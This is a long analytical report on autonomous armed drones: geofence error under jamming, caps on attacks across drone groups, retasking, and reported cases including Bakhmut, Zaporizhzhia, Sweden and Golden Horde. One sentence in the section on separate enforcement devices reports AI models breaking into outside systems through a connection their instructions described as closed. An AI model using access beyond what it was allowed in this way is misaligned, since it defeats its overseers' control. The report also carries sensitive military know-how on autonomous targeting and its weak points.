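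Some geofence software allows for poor reception. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) gives an example for an autonomous aircraft that must stay within a four-sided area. The software uses the aircraft's position, its speed and the reported accuracy of the position. The reported accuracy is useful when the signal is weak, but a receiver that has accepted a counterfeit signal may still report excellent accuracy. Comparing the satellite position with the one from inertial sensors gives some protection against this, since the two should roughly agree.

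### How drift shrinks the example zone

Suppose the drones lose satellite navigation as they enter the commander's 5-by-4-kilometre zone, and their estimated position then drifts by one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour, a common rating for the inertial units in crewed aircraft. The error is about 0.6 kilometres after 20 minutes and 1.2 kilometres after 40.

To be sure the drone stays inside, the software has to move every edge inward by that distance. This takes twice the error off both the length and the width, so the usable area is (5 − 2*p*) × (4 − 2*p*) square kilometres. The last column of the table adds an invented 0.2 kilometres for stopping distance and weapon effects.

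| Minutes since the last position fix | Error in position | Share of the zone left | Share left with a further 0.2 km margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 km | 100% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.3 km | 74% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.6 km | 52% | 40% |
| 40 | 1.2 km | 19% | 12% |

If the nine howitzers in the example were spread evenly across the zone, fewer than two would remain within reach at the end of the window, even without the further margin. A commander who wanted 20 usable square kilometres after 40 minutes would have to approve a zone of about 7.5 by 6.5 kilometres, or 48 square kilometres. Staff would have to check more than twice as much ground for civilians and friendly troops.

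Even with this margin, a drone can leave the zone, because manufacturers usually quote drift as an error that about half of flights stay within. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, a drone flying along the shrunken edge is actually outside the zone about 12% of the time. Doubling the margin reduces this to under 1%, but then only 19% of the zone is left after 20 minutes, and nothing after about 32 minutes.

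Drift also makes the named target list less reliable. If the software accepts matches only within 100 metres of a listed gun's last known position, the drift exceeds that radius after just over three minutes. After that, the software may reject the listed gun or accept a different vehicle.

Most small drones would do worse than the table suggests. Young and colleagues note that their makers choose sensors for low weight and cost, which usually means a satellite receiver and a lower-grade inertial unit. If such a unit drifted ten times as fast, the error would reach 2 kilometres after six and a half minutes, which is half the width of the zone and would leave no usable area. Drift in cheap sensors also tends to speed up over time, so assuming a constant rate underestimates the error on longer flights.

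Drones can correct drift without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored data. Visual navigation matches camera pictures with satellite images, and terrain navigation matches the measured height of the ground with an elevation map. Each match gives a new fix, so the error depends on the time since the last match, not how long the jamming has lasted. With a match accurate to 50 metres every five minutes, the aircraft-grade unit would never be off by more than about 0.2 kilometres, and 82% of the zone would stay usable. The unit that drifts ten times as fast would need a match every 30 seconds to do as well.

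Neither method works everywhere. Water and flat fields have few features to match, snow and darkness hide them, and shelling makes the reference pictures out of date. A wrong match is worse than no match, because the software then narrows its margin around a false position.

### Four armed drones in Finland

Four Ukrainian military drones, all carrying explosives, came down in Finland in March and April 2026, causing no injuries or property damage. Lehto (2026), in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, reports that Finnish police and border guards concluded that September that the drones were part of Ukraine's response to the Russian invasion and had not been aimed at Finland. Strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown them off course. Ukraine had apologized in March and blamed Russian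 electronic warfare, the German broadcaster DW reported at the time.

Wind matters most when a drone cannot measure its movement over the ground. If it steers only by compass and airspeed, a crosswind of 10 metres a second carries it 24 kilometres sideways in 40 minutes, about 20 times the inertial drift in the table. The Finnish findings, as Lehto reports them, do not cover how these drones navigated without satellites or whether they carried a geofence. The case is therefore evidence of how far armed drones can stray, but not of a geofence failing.

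It also shows why what a drone does at the boundary needs thought. A Finnish-language report, Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), says that only one of the four drones exploded when it fell. The other three came down with their explosives intact, one of them on a frozen lake. Some stray drones have done damage in neighbouring countries. Livingstone reports that one hit a Latvian oil depot in May and exploded, and that Lithuania attributes such incidents to Russian spoofing.

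A geofence that accounted for error in the drone's estimated position could have helped against jamming. The drone could have disarmed itself once the possible error was large enough that it might have crossed a border, wherever it actually was. But it would then have given up the mission over the sea or over Russia, and an army that launches long-range drones through heavy jamming every night may not accept that loss.

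### Why enforcement belongs in a separate device

On 2 August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Dill and colleagues use the incident to illustrate what they call the fly-away hazard. The geofence on a typical commercial drone offers little protection against this hazard. It shares a processor, operating system and sensors with the autopilot, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too.

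Safeguard is a separate unit with its own positioning equipment. It follows a principle called simplex architecture, in which a simple system that engineers can check thoroughly constrains a complex one that they can't. The warning signal goes to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone around. The terminate signal goes through a separate line to a mechanism that can cut the motors or release a parachute, so it works even if the autopilot has stopped responding.

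NASA's engineers first tested Safeguard on a drone without connecting it to anything else on board, while the drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular zone. It gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. They then connected it to the controls and planned a flight about 200 metres long over a street, at 8 metres a second, with a stay-out zone over a junction on the route. Safeguard's warning made the drone stop and back away from the junction each of the three times it approached.

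For the next flight, the engineers simulated an autopilot failure. The drone did not respond to any command, including Safeguard's warning, and kept flying towards the junction. Safeguard triggered a landing at the terminate boundary, and the drone never entered the stay-out zone.

The team also used formal verification, a mathematical proof that an algorithm meets its specification. They proved many of the core geometric functions correct for numbers of unlimited precision. Nobody can offer a comparable proof for a neural network that recognizes howitzers. The proofs don't cover the rounding that real computers do, so the team also compared the code with the specification at 200 points for each of 500 polygons. Wherever the two disagreed, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge, where the disagreement would hardly matter.

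The tests are limited evidence about war because they used slow multirotor drones over a NASA campus, and the engineers were still working out how to allow for wind. They degraded the satellite signal by flying close to buildings, not by hostile interference. Their second position source was a network of small ground transmitters, which an army could hardly install around enemy artillery. Ancel (2024) describes later NASA flight tests of safety functions that run independently of the autopilot, with real-time risk assessment added, but these tests were also for civilian drones over cities.

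On an armed drone, a similar device could control the circuit that arms the warhead. The mission-planning software could choose any route or target, but the warhead would stay unarmed unless the device's own polygon, clock and attack counter all permitted the attack. This would protect against a fault in the planning software or a plan that nobody had foreseen, but not against spoofing if both systems relied on the same receiver. The device also could not distinguish a howitzer from a tractor, so the limit on targets would still depend on the detector.

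The planning software must also be unable to rewrite the device's limits, and people have to enter those limits correctly. Dill and colleagues regard the polygons as the stored data most vulnerable to error, and NASA's procedures for them draw on the standards for airliners' navigation databases. Their requirements include a record of every change and evidence that the data are still valid for the period of use. A set-up mistake can defeat a boundary outside aviation too. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic describes tests in which its models broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration left open an internet connection that their instructions described as closed.

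### DJI's change from barriers to warnings

Geofences on consumer drones have become weaker in the United States. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, had used them since 2013 to keep its drones away from places such as airports and prisons. From 13 January 2025, an update to its American flight apps turned the no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app now alerts the pilot, who decides whether to fly on and is responsible for getting permission.

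DJI argued that regulators had since published their own maps and introduced remote identification, which lets authorities trace a drone in flight. It also presented the change as returning control to the operator. The barriers had been voluntary from the start. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that the US aviation regulator requires only that operators receive a warning. DJI, quoted by the trade site Newsshooter, said the system had always been "an educational – not an enforcement – tool".

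That reasoning depends on a pilot who sees the alert and can turn the drone around. A warning alone would do nothing on an attack drone without a radio link, because no pilot could act on it. The change also came as an ordinary software update, which operators install by tapping a button. A commander's limits on an armed drone are only as secure as the controls on who may install new software or load a new map.

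### Counting attacks and cancelling zones across a group

Each drone can enforce an area and a time limit alone, but a cap on the group's attacks depends on a shared count. Suppose eight of the commander's 12 drones carry one warhead each and the cap is six attacks. While the drones are in contact, each reports its attacks and they all keep the same count. If jamming splits the group in two, with four armed drones on each side, neither half can count more than four attacks, so both keep attacking and the group makes eight attacks in total.

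Designers of distributed databases face the same problem. When a network splits, each part can carry on and risk contradicting the other, or it can stop and wait. A drone group can avoid this choice if the commander divides the cap before launch. Only six of the eight armed drones receive a permit, each for one attack. The group then can't exceed six attacks, even if every drone loses contact with the others.

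The drawback is that the drones make fewer attacks. Suppose the enemy has a one-in-four chance of shooting down each armed drone before it can attack, and there are more than enough targets for the drones that survive.

| How the group applies the cap of six | Average number of attacks | Chance of more than six |
|---|---|---|
| Shared count, drones always in contact | 5.5 | 0% |
| Each drone keeps its own count, no contact | 6 | 37% |
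| Six permits issued before launch, no contact | 4.5 | 0% |

With permits, the group therefore makes one fewer attack on average than it would with a perfect radio link. Drones still in contact can recover some of these lost attacks by passing permits on, for example from a drone with a faulty camera to one that has found a gun. The sender must delete its permit before the receiver may use it. If the message is lost, the permit disappears and the group makes one fewer attack, which is the safer error.

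A drone that goes silent may have attacked, crashed or lost its link, and the others can't tell which. If they reissue its permit, the group may exceed the cap, so they have to treat the permit as used. With a named target list, the commander can tie each permit to one gun. This prevents two drones that are out of contact from attacking the same gun, but a drone whose gun has driven away has nothing left to attack.

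Cancelling a zone is even harder, because the order to stop has to reach every drone. Suppose that the commander closes a 40-minute zone after 15 minutes because a column of refugees has entered it. Drones that receive the order stop. A drone that has lost its link still has a valid polygon and a running clock, so it may keep attacking for the remaining 25 minutes.

One remedy is to let permission expire unless the commander renews it. If each renewal lasts five minutes, no drone can start an attack more than five minutes after the last one. But jamming that blocks renewals also ends the mission within five minutes, and jamming was the reason for giving the drones this freedom. A longer interval lets the group keep working through longer gaps in contact, but it also leaves the refugees at risk for longer. Software cannot remove this trade-off, so the commander has to decide before launch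 how long the drones may keep attacking if a cancellation doesn't reach them.

Drones that have received a cancellation can pass it on to any others they meet. Any drone could relay an order to stop, but an extension of the zone or the time window would need approval directly from the commander, because a false extension can kill people, while a false stop usually only ends a mission. Orders to stop still need authentication, or an enemy could end every attack by forging one.

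## What happened when drones were released into an area to find their own targets?

In mid-2024, ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew into an area near Bakhmut without a radio link, so nobody could have cancelled their attack once it began. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, disclosed the test in June 2026. Three other cases became public over the next few months: a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Swedish trial on a test range, and a demonstration by the drone-software company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. According to published accounts, software selected the target in Ukraine and Sweden. In Maryland, an operator selected the target and the drones only had to hit it.

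### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Kokhanovskyy described the test to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event in London. People chose the area, programmed the quadcopters and launched them. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, which retells the interview, reports that when the drones reached the area, they switched to a "Terminator mode" and began to search. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). There was no video either.

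The order seems to have limited targets only by area. Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". That can't be literally true, because the drones would then have attacked trees. The software must have had some target profile, presumably people and vehicles, and could attack any match inside the area. The Substack author craigssmith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, says that a human approves the box and the software may then attack anything it recognizes inside, without anyone deciding about a particular person or truck. US doctrine doesn't allow a kill box to be used this way, because crews must still identify each target.

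Piloted drones flew over afterwards to check the result, which Kokhanovskyy gave as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If one drone hit each of these three targets, the other seven of the ten crashed, missed, found nothing or hit something that the pilots didn't count. A pilot who arrives later can see a body and a wrecked truck, but can't easily tell which weapon was responsible, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that front. The pilot also can't see what the autonomous drones examined and left alone.

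Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. PCWPlus reports that his present company took no part in the test, though he says he knows about it at first hand. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed it, and official policy bars AI from the final stage of an attack. The claim is awkward for his government, which makes it somewhat more credible. But Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in autonomy, as Small Wars Journal reports elsewhere that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. Other officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, so the disclosure came at a good time for anyone who wants them.

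An earlier UN panel report, from March 2021, described Turkish-made drones in Libya that could attack without a data link to an operator. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) points out that the report left it unclear whether the drones had killed anyone.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian winged drone heading for a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and killed three civilians, aged 19, 41 and 48. Officials counted two dead and nine injured that day, according to *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026). The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that normally has an operator and a radio link. The New York Times published an investigation in August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider summarize.

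On this account, people chose a particular petrol station in advance and loaded pictures of the terrain so that the drone could follow its route there by camera. Software was then supposed to pick out a target there, and its training included propane tanks. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, says in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that these drones usually run YOLOv5, a freely available detector.

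The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there without reaching a tank. The three people therefore died because they were close to the crash, not because software mistook them for something else. People had largely chosen the target the drone was flying towards.

The evidence here is stronger than for Bakhmut, though it supports some parts of the account better than others. The evidence that a drone killed three people does not depend on the software analysis. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode. Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed this from photographs. Ukraine's investigators say that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. This explanation predates the deaths. *Russia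 begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) had reported Beskrestnov's warning about these drones three days earlier.

The hardware alone doesn't prove that a drone chose its target. A missile on a fixed route needs no antenna, and The Insider notes that Ukrainian intelligence found the same Nvidia module in a Russian cruise missile. The claim depends mainly on the drone's code. Ukrainian experts say the code shows which types of object the drone could recognize and attack, but only a flight log could show whether it had picked out a tank before it hit the building. Meduza also points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article.

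Oddly, the computer was unencrypted, although a drone of the same type that Ukraine shot down that week carried a charge to destroy it if anybody opened the cover, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Perhaps the designers relied on the charge instead. The findings on the code and the missing antennas all come from Ukraine, which has an interest in stricter controls on the chips that reach Russia. It therefore seems right that the headline of Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes the conclusion to Ukraine.

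### A Swedish drone that ranked what it found

The Swedish trial, which made the news in September 2026, took place that January on a snow-covered test range. The company Scaleout Systems had put its software on a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA. People set the mission and its limits, pressed a button to start it and kept a pilot on standby. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map that people had drawn.

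InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that a drone's software detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and flew the drone to it, where the drone dropped an explosive charge. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) adds that the screen showed an identification probability of 89% before the automatic strike.

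The Swedish software had to decide which object was most worth attacking, whereas in the howitzer example any six matching guns would do. Crews and staff normally make that judgment during target validation. The 89% figure can't have settled it, because it measures only how well an object fits a label. Somebody presumably gave the software an order of importance beforehand. An enemy who learned that order could protect a whole column by parking a dummy of the top-ranked vehicle in front of it.

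*Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes the drone as needing "zero external comms", but InternetUA reports that the link to the pilot stayed open throughout. Both can be true if the software didn't need the link, but then the trial only shows how the drone behaves when someone can still stop it. InternetUA also reports that BAE's press release about the three-day event didn't mention the strike. "NATO-backed" in the headlines refers to NATO's start-up accelerator, DIANA, which picked Scaleout for its 2025 programme, as Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explains. Being picked for an accelerator doesn't show how well the drone identifies vehicles.

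The onboard computer was a Jetson Orin Nano, from the same family as the one in the Russian wreckage. Because this hardware is cheap and common, the cases differ mostly in what people loaded onto the computers and where they sent the drones.

### Five aim points on a tank

Auterion's demonstration left much less to software. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of an article by Katrina Manson, describes five quadcopters taking off from a field in Maryland to target a working British tank from 1984. The operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone, marked five patches of pixels on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button.

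Each drone then locked on to its own patch and flew the last 200 metres alone. If the tank had moved, the drones would have followed it. They carried chalk instead of explosives and hit the tank's side one after another, raising a cloud of reddish dust. The tank survived, but one drone caught fire.

The operator had already chosen the object and even the spot on it, so the software controlled only the flying and the timing. This is a semi-autonomous weapon by Work's test. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres in ten seconds, which leaves little time for a civilian to walk into the scene. But even in that time, software that follows a patch of pixels from one frame to the next may lose it in smoke or switch to another vehicle that passes in front.

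The company had already tried this with live warheads. On 13 January 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator assigned three targets to three drones, which flew to them and struck, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The targets were inflatable tanks, which armies use as decoys, so the strike tested coordination and not the ability to tell real targets from false ones.

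### White pickups outside the zone

Manson's article also covers a June 2026 trial that is more informative about zones than any of the demonstrations. It was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for autonomous drone groups. Drones from several companies had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. The software could find targets by itself, but a commander had to confirm each one.

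Some of the drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian vehicles parked outside the operational zone. The commanders rejected the proposals. A defence official thinks the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it learned to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

The official spoke anonymously and didn't name the companies. But someone who admits a failure in their own programme has little reason to exaggerate it, so this account deserves more trust than a manufacturer's report of a hit. The official described two mistakes, one about the type of vehicle and one about the area. A separate device that kept the warhead unarmed outside the zone would have prevented an attack on these pickups, but not if they had been parked inside it. No commander was there to reject targets proposed by the drones near Bakhmut.

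### How much each order excluded

We can compare the four orders by applying them to the same place, the commander's zone of 5 by 4 kilometres, which holds six howitzers and 300 cars, tractors, lorries and wrecks. We add a petrol station with two propane tanks and assume that the software never mislabels anything.

| Order | Open to attack, out of 308 objects | Left to the software |
|---|---|---|
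| Anything in the area (Bakhmut) | All 308, and anyone on foot | Which ones, and in what order |
| The most valuable military vehicle (Sweden) | 6 howitzers | Which one ranks highest |
| A propane tank at a particular petrol station (Zaporizhzhia) | 2 tanks | Which tank |
| Marked points on one vehicle (Maryland) | 1 vehicle | How to fly there |

By this count, the order in Zaporizhzhia was nearly as narrow as the one in Maryland, yet it is the only one of the four known to have killed civilians. The count covers what a drone may aim at but leaves out the people next to the target and whatever lies along the route. Better recognition would not have made the strike safe, because a drone that cleared the building would have flown on to the propane tanks of a petrol station with people around it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the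 operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but they had also selected the petrol station, and that choice caused most of the danger.

Near Bakhmut, the order excluded almost no targets, so protection depended entirely on the choice of area. The Substack author argues that releasing drones under such an order is easier to justify on a stretch of front without civilians than in a city, because a commander can more safely assume that everyone there is hostile. How far this holds depends on the size of the area and how long the drones could search it, but neither Tom's Hardware nor Small Wars Journal gives these figures. Even an area with no civilians may contain a medic, a wounded soldier or a Ukrainian patrol that has taken a wrong turn.

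None of the four cases shows how a drone group behaves when its members choose targets and divide the work. Small Wars Journal calls the ten quadcopters a swarm, but nothing Kokhanovskyy says in these accounts suggests that they exchanged messages. The drone in Zaporizhzhia flew with about five others, none of which sent radio signals, so they could hardly have divided targets among themselves in flight. The Swedish drone worked alone. Auterion's drones attacked as a group, but a person had given each one its aim point.

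### Small numbers and interested parties

A few successful strikes are weak evidence of a weapon's reliability. If a drone succeeds in all *n* of its attempts, the lowest true success rate that would produce such a run one time in 20 is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. That is 5% for the single Swedish strike, 37% for the three hits in Florida and 55% for the five in Maryland. Even these figures are too high, because the drones in each demonstration shared an operator and a test site, so their attempts were not really independent.

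Counting hits also doesn't measure the risk to civilians from false matches. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly matches no more than 2% of ordinary objects, the rate in the howitzer example, testers would have to show it at least 149 such objects without a false match.

Lorenz Meier, who runs Auterion, told Manson that drones with its technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, several hundred of them with software that helps to recognize targets. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he was unable to comment. Meier also said that a human commander always checks a target that the software has found, so these strikes don't show what happens when nobody checks. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), whose summary is labeled "AI generated", reports that systems from six of seven companies passed Ukraine's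 tests of drones that find and strike moving ground targets. That result doesn't show how often a drone that passed would attack the wrong vehicle.

Which incidents become public also depends on who benefits from the publicity. Makers announce hits, and Ukraine publicizes Russian strikes that kill civilians. Hardly anyone has a reason to report a drone that searched for half an hour and found nothing, or one that hit a tractor where nobody saw it. A drone without a communications link sends back no video, and if it explodes, its log is usually lost. Much of what is known about the Russian drones comes from those that didn't explode.

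## What kinds of retasking are possible during a mission?

Retasking is any change to the plan after launch, whether it only swaps two drones or gives the whole group a new purpose. For example, the original plan no longer works if, ten minutes into the mission, enemy fire has brought down one of the commander's 12 drones, a howitzer on the approved target list has driven away, and an unexpected rocket launcher has entered the zone.

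### Six changes to one mission

The table sorts retasking by what it changes, smallest change first. Each change can come from a person giving orders over a radio link, a rule loaded before launch, or the planner, the software that divides work among the drones.

| What changes | A person orders it | A preloaded rule triggers it | The drones' planner makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drone attacks which approved target | An operator gives gun 3 to drone 7 | If a drone is lost, the nearest armed drone takes its gun | Drones swap guns after comparing distances and batteries |
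| The order of attack | An operator puts gun 5 first | Any gun that opens fire moves to the front of the queue | The planner finds the order that should destroy most guns in time |
| The target, for another of the same class | An operator points out a seventh howitzer | If a listed gun is missing, attack the nearest other howitzer | The planner finds a seventh howitzer and adds it |
| The type of target | The commander adds the rocket launcher | If an air-defence radar switches on, attack it | The planner rates the launcher as a bigger danger and attacks it |
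| The zone or the time window | The commander adds ten minutes | If a gun leaves the zone, follow it for up to 1 km | The planner follows a gun across the boundary |
| The mission's aim | The commander switches the group to protecting a bridge | Once all six guns are destroyed, protect the bridge | The planner goes after ammunition lorries to silence the guns |

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a study of US policy, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, where an operator can step in, from control by design, where people rely on how they built and tested a system. Jamming removes direct control, leaving the group with only its rules and its planner. A commander can read a rule before launch and work out its consequences. A planner, however, compares many possible plans and picks the one that scores best on a measure its engineers set, so the group may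 carry out a plan that nobody has seen.

Ukrainian forces already leave the two smallest kinds of retasking to software. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that they use small groups of armed drones that run software from the American start-up Swarmer and decide among themselves which drone attacks first and when.

### Which changes stay inside the authorization?

Retasking stays inside the authorization if the commander had already allowed every strike that the new tasking permits. We can describe a strike by the object *x*, its place *p*, the time of impact *t*, and the strike's number *n* in the group's count of attacks. If *A* is the set of strikes that the authorization allows, and *B* is the set that the group may carry out after the retasking, then the retasking is inside the authorization if *B* ⊆ *A*.

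In both versions of the example, *p* must lie in the 5 by 4 kilometre zone, *t* must fall within the 40-minute period, and *n* can be at most 6. The versions differ only in *x*, which is one of six named howitzers in the list version and any enemy self-propelled howitzer in the class version.

| Retasking | List version | Class version |
|---|---|---|
| Another drone takes over a target | Inside | Inside |
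| The drones attack in a different order | Inside | Inside |
| An unlisted howitzer replaces a missing one | Outside | Inside |
| The group attacks a rocket launcher | Outside | Outside |
| The zone grows or the window gets longer | Outside | Outside |
| The mission gets a new aim | Outside if the aim permits any new strike | Outside if the aim permits any new strike |

The first two changes can leave the planner millions of options. If eight armed drones carry one warhead each and one drone attacks each of the six listed guns, there are 20,160 ways to assign drones to guns and 720 orders in which to attack them. That makes more than 14 million plans, all against the same six guns. The number of options a planner has is therefore a poor measure of its control over which targets are attacked.

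The class order and the list order give different results only when another howitzer replaces a missing one. The class order already covers the replacement, but the list order requires a new decision before the drones can attack it. So an official who promises that drones "cannot choose new targets" might mean that they attack only the guns people picked, or only that they will not switch from howitzers to something else.

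A smaller zone, a shorter window or an order to stop always passes the test, because each only removes permitted strikes. A new aim can pass for the same reason. If the commander tells the group to attack only the guns shelling a bridge, the group has fewer permitted strikes than before, even though the mission now has a different purpose. Protecting the bridge against everything would mean attacking tanks and infantry as well, which neither the original orders nor the new ones permit. A planner that could set such an aim for itself would come close to having operational discretion.

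The test does not depend on who makes the change, so the authorization must also specify who may change a mission's parameters. A commander may go outside the old limits by approving new ones, but a planner without that power may not. The Geneva talks also cover who may make such changes.

Preloaded rules need particular care because a commander who approves a rule also approves every strike it permits. Suppose the zone contains nine howitzers, and the list version has six entries and includes the rule "if a listed gun is missing, attack any other howitzer in the zone". If one listed gun drives away, the drones may attack any of the eight howitzers that remain, so the commander has in effect approved a class of target even though the list has only six entries.

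An authorization can also be so broad that the test excludes almost nothing. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut reportedly had permission to attack whatever they found in their area, so almost any change of target would still have been authorized.

### Golden Horde's playbook

The US Air Force tested retasking on real bombs in Golden Horde, a programme it started in 2019. Brigadier General Anthony Genatempo, who ran the service's weapons programmes, explained the basic idea in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL's New Goal*. Two weapons reach a target four minutes before a second pair sent to make sure it is destroyed. If the first pair destroys the target, the second pair has those four minutes to divert to "Target B".

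DSIAC's *The Air Force Wants to Unleash a Robotic "Golden Horde" on Adversaries* (2019) describes an early version of the idea. Spare missiles would check a list of alternate targets, work out which ones they could still reach and recommend a switch, which a human controller would approve or refuse. In the flight tests that followed, the bombs assigned themselves to targets without human approval.

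The Air Force Research Laboratory used modified Small Diameter Bombs, which glide to their targets. Colonel Garry Haase of the laboratory says in AFCEA's *Air Force Advances Weapons That Collaborate* that engineers replaced the laser seeker in the bomb's nose with a radio, a small computer and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers.

The software uses a method that AFRL calls "play calling", after American football. Before the flight, people load a playbook and rules of engagement. A play is a behaviour for the whole group, which the software switches on or off when preset conditions are met. For example, if a new threat ranks above the current target, two bombs may leave the group to attack it while the rest fly on. According to AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum*, the rules of engagement set out which actions the bombs may and may not take, and what they should do if they find no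 acceptable option.

This combines a preloaded rule with a planner. People write a playbook of conditions and permitted responses, and the software works out which two bombs should divert. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in September 2020, more than a year into development, that the Air Force was still figuring out how to write a good one.

### Three flight tests

On 15 December 2020 an F-16 released two of the bombs, which made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The jammer was not the highest-priority target under the rules loaded before the flight, so the software chose the two targets that ranked highest. Both bombs hit a failsafe location instead. According to AFRL (2021), an improper software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system.

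Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, called this a partial success, which seems fair. The planner worked, and when the retasking failed, the bombs went to a failsafe point that people had chosen beforehand. That was harmless on a test range. In a war, somebody would have to find a failsafe point with no civilians nearby, and the area would have to stay clear until impact. The same fault would be far more dangerous if the lost command were an order to stop, because the bomb would carry out a cancelled strike.

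AFRL corrected the software, and on 19 February 2021 the Air Force dropped four bombs. AFRL reported that the bombs identified a "pop-up" target, divided several targets among themselves and struck at coordinated times.

The last test, on 25 May 2021 at White Sands in New Mexico, used six bombs from two F-16s. This time a ground station sent the group an in-flight message to attack a new high-priority target. AFRL says that two bombs also made a synchronized attack on a single location, and two others made a synchronized attack on two separate targets. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* reports that the bombs hit every planned target.

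All these accounts come from the organizations that built or tested the bombs, and three flights with 12 bombs are too few to estimate a failure rate. The tests show that bombs can divide targets among themselves and accept a new target during a short flight. They don't show how well the software would distinguish military targets from civilian ones, because the bombs flew only against test targets on military ranges.

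### What the bombs could not decide

AFRL's fact sheet calls the bombs "semi-autonomous" because they engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator selected during mission planning. Scott reports that the system can select only from the set plays and cannot violate its rules of engagement. So the bombs could allocate targets among themselves and set the order and timing of attacks, but they could not add a target or create a new play.

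AFRL's announcement of the first test also calls the bombs semi-autonomous, but for a different reason, that they follow predefined rules and carry out only approved plays. This is a much weaker condition. A playbook could include the play "attack any radar that switches on", and bombs running it would follow every rule while attacking radars that nobody had picked. Such bombs would be autonomous under Work's distinction, which depends on whether a person chose the target or group of targets.

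AFRL's account of the second test doesn't make clear whether planners had entered the pop-up target itself before the flight, which would put the attack within a named list, or only its type, which would mean the bombs were working from a target class. The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* pointed out after the first test that the same technology could allow a launch into a general area with no target identified in advance. That would require a less restrictive playbook but no new hardware on the bombs.

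The Air Force did not put the bombs into service. AFRL cancelled planned flights with decoys and moved the work into a simulation environment called the Colosseum. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that General Arnold Bunch, who headed Air Force Materiel Command, did not expect Golden Horde to go straight into a "program of record" (a funded procurement programme).

### A Tomahawk redirected by people

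With the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, people make all the decisions that the Golden Horde software made. The Block IV version entered service in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. Controllers can switch the missile in flight to any of 15 alternate targets loaded before launch, or send it to any GPS coordinates, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025). It can also circle over an area while they decide.

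The authorization covers a switch to any of the 15 alternates if the commander approved all of them before launch. It may not cover new coordinates, in which case someone with the authority must approve the strike during the flight. Lieutenant Byrnes, a strike officer on a destroyer, explained in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2005) that the missile controller sends the message but acts on the direction of a separate tasking authority.

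The Navy and the missile's maker, Raytheon, demonstrated this in a test off California. A Tomahawk launched from the destroyer USS Gridley took a photograph, sent it to fleet headquarters and began to circle. Controllers in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on San Nicolas Island, and it dived onto the target. Microwave Journal's *US Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Network-Enabled Tomahawk Cruise Missiles in Flight* notes that the test was meant to show control of many missiles at once, but only one was real and computers simulated the others.

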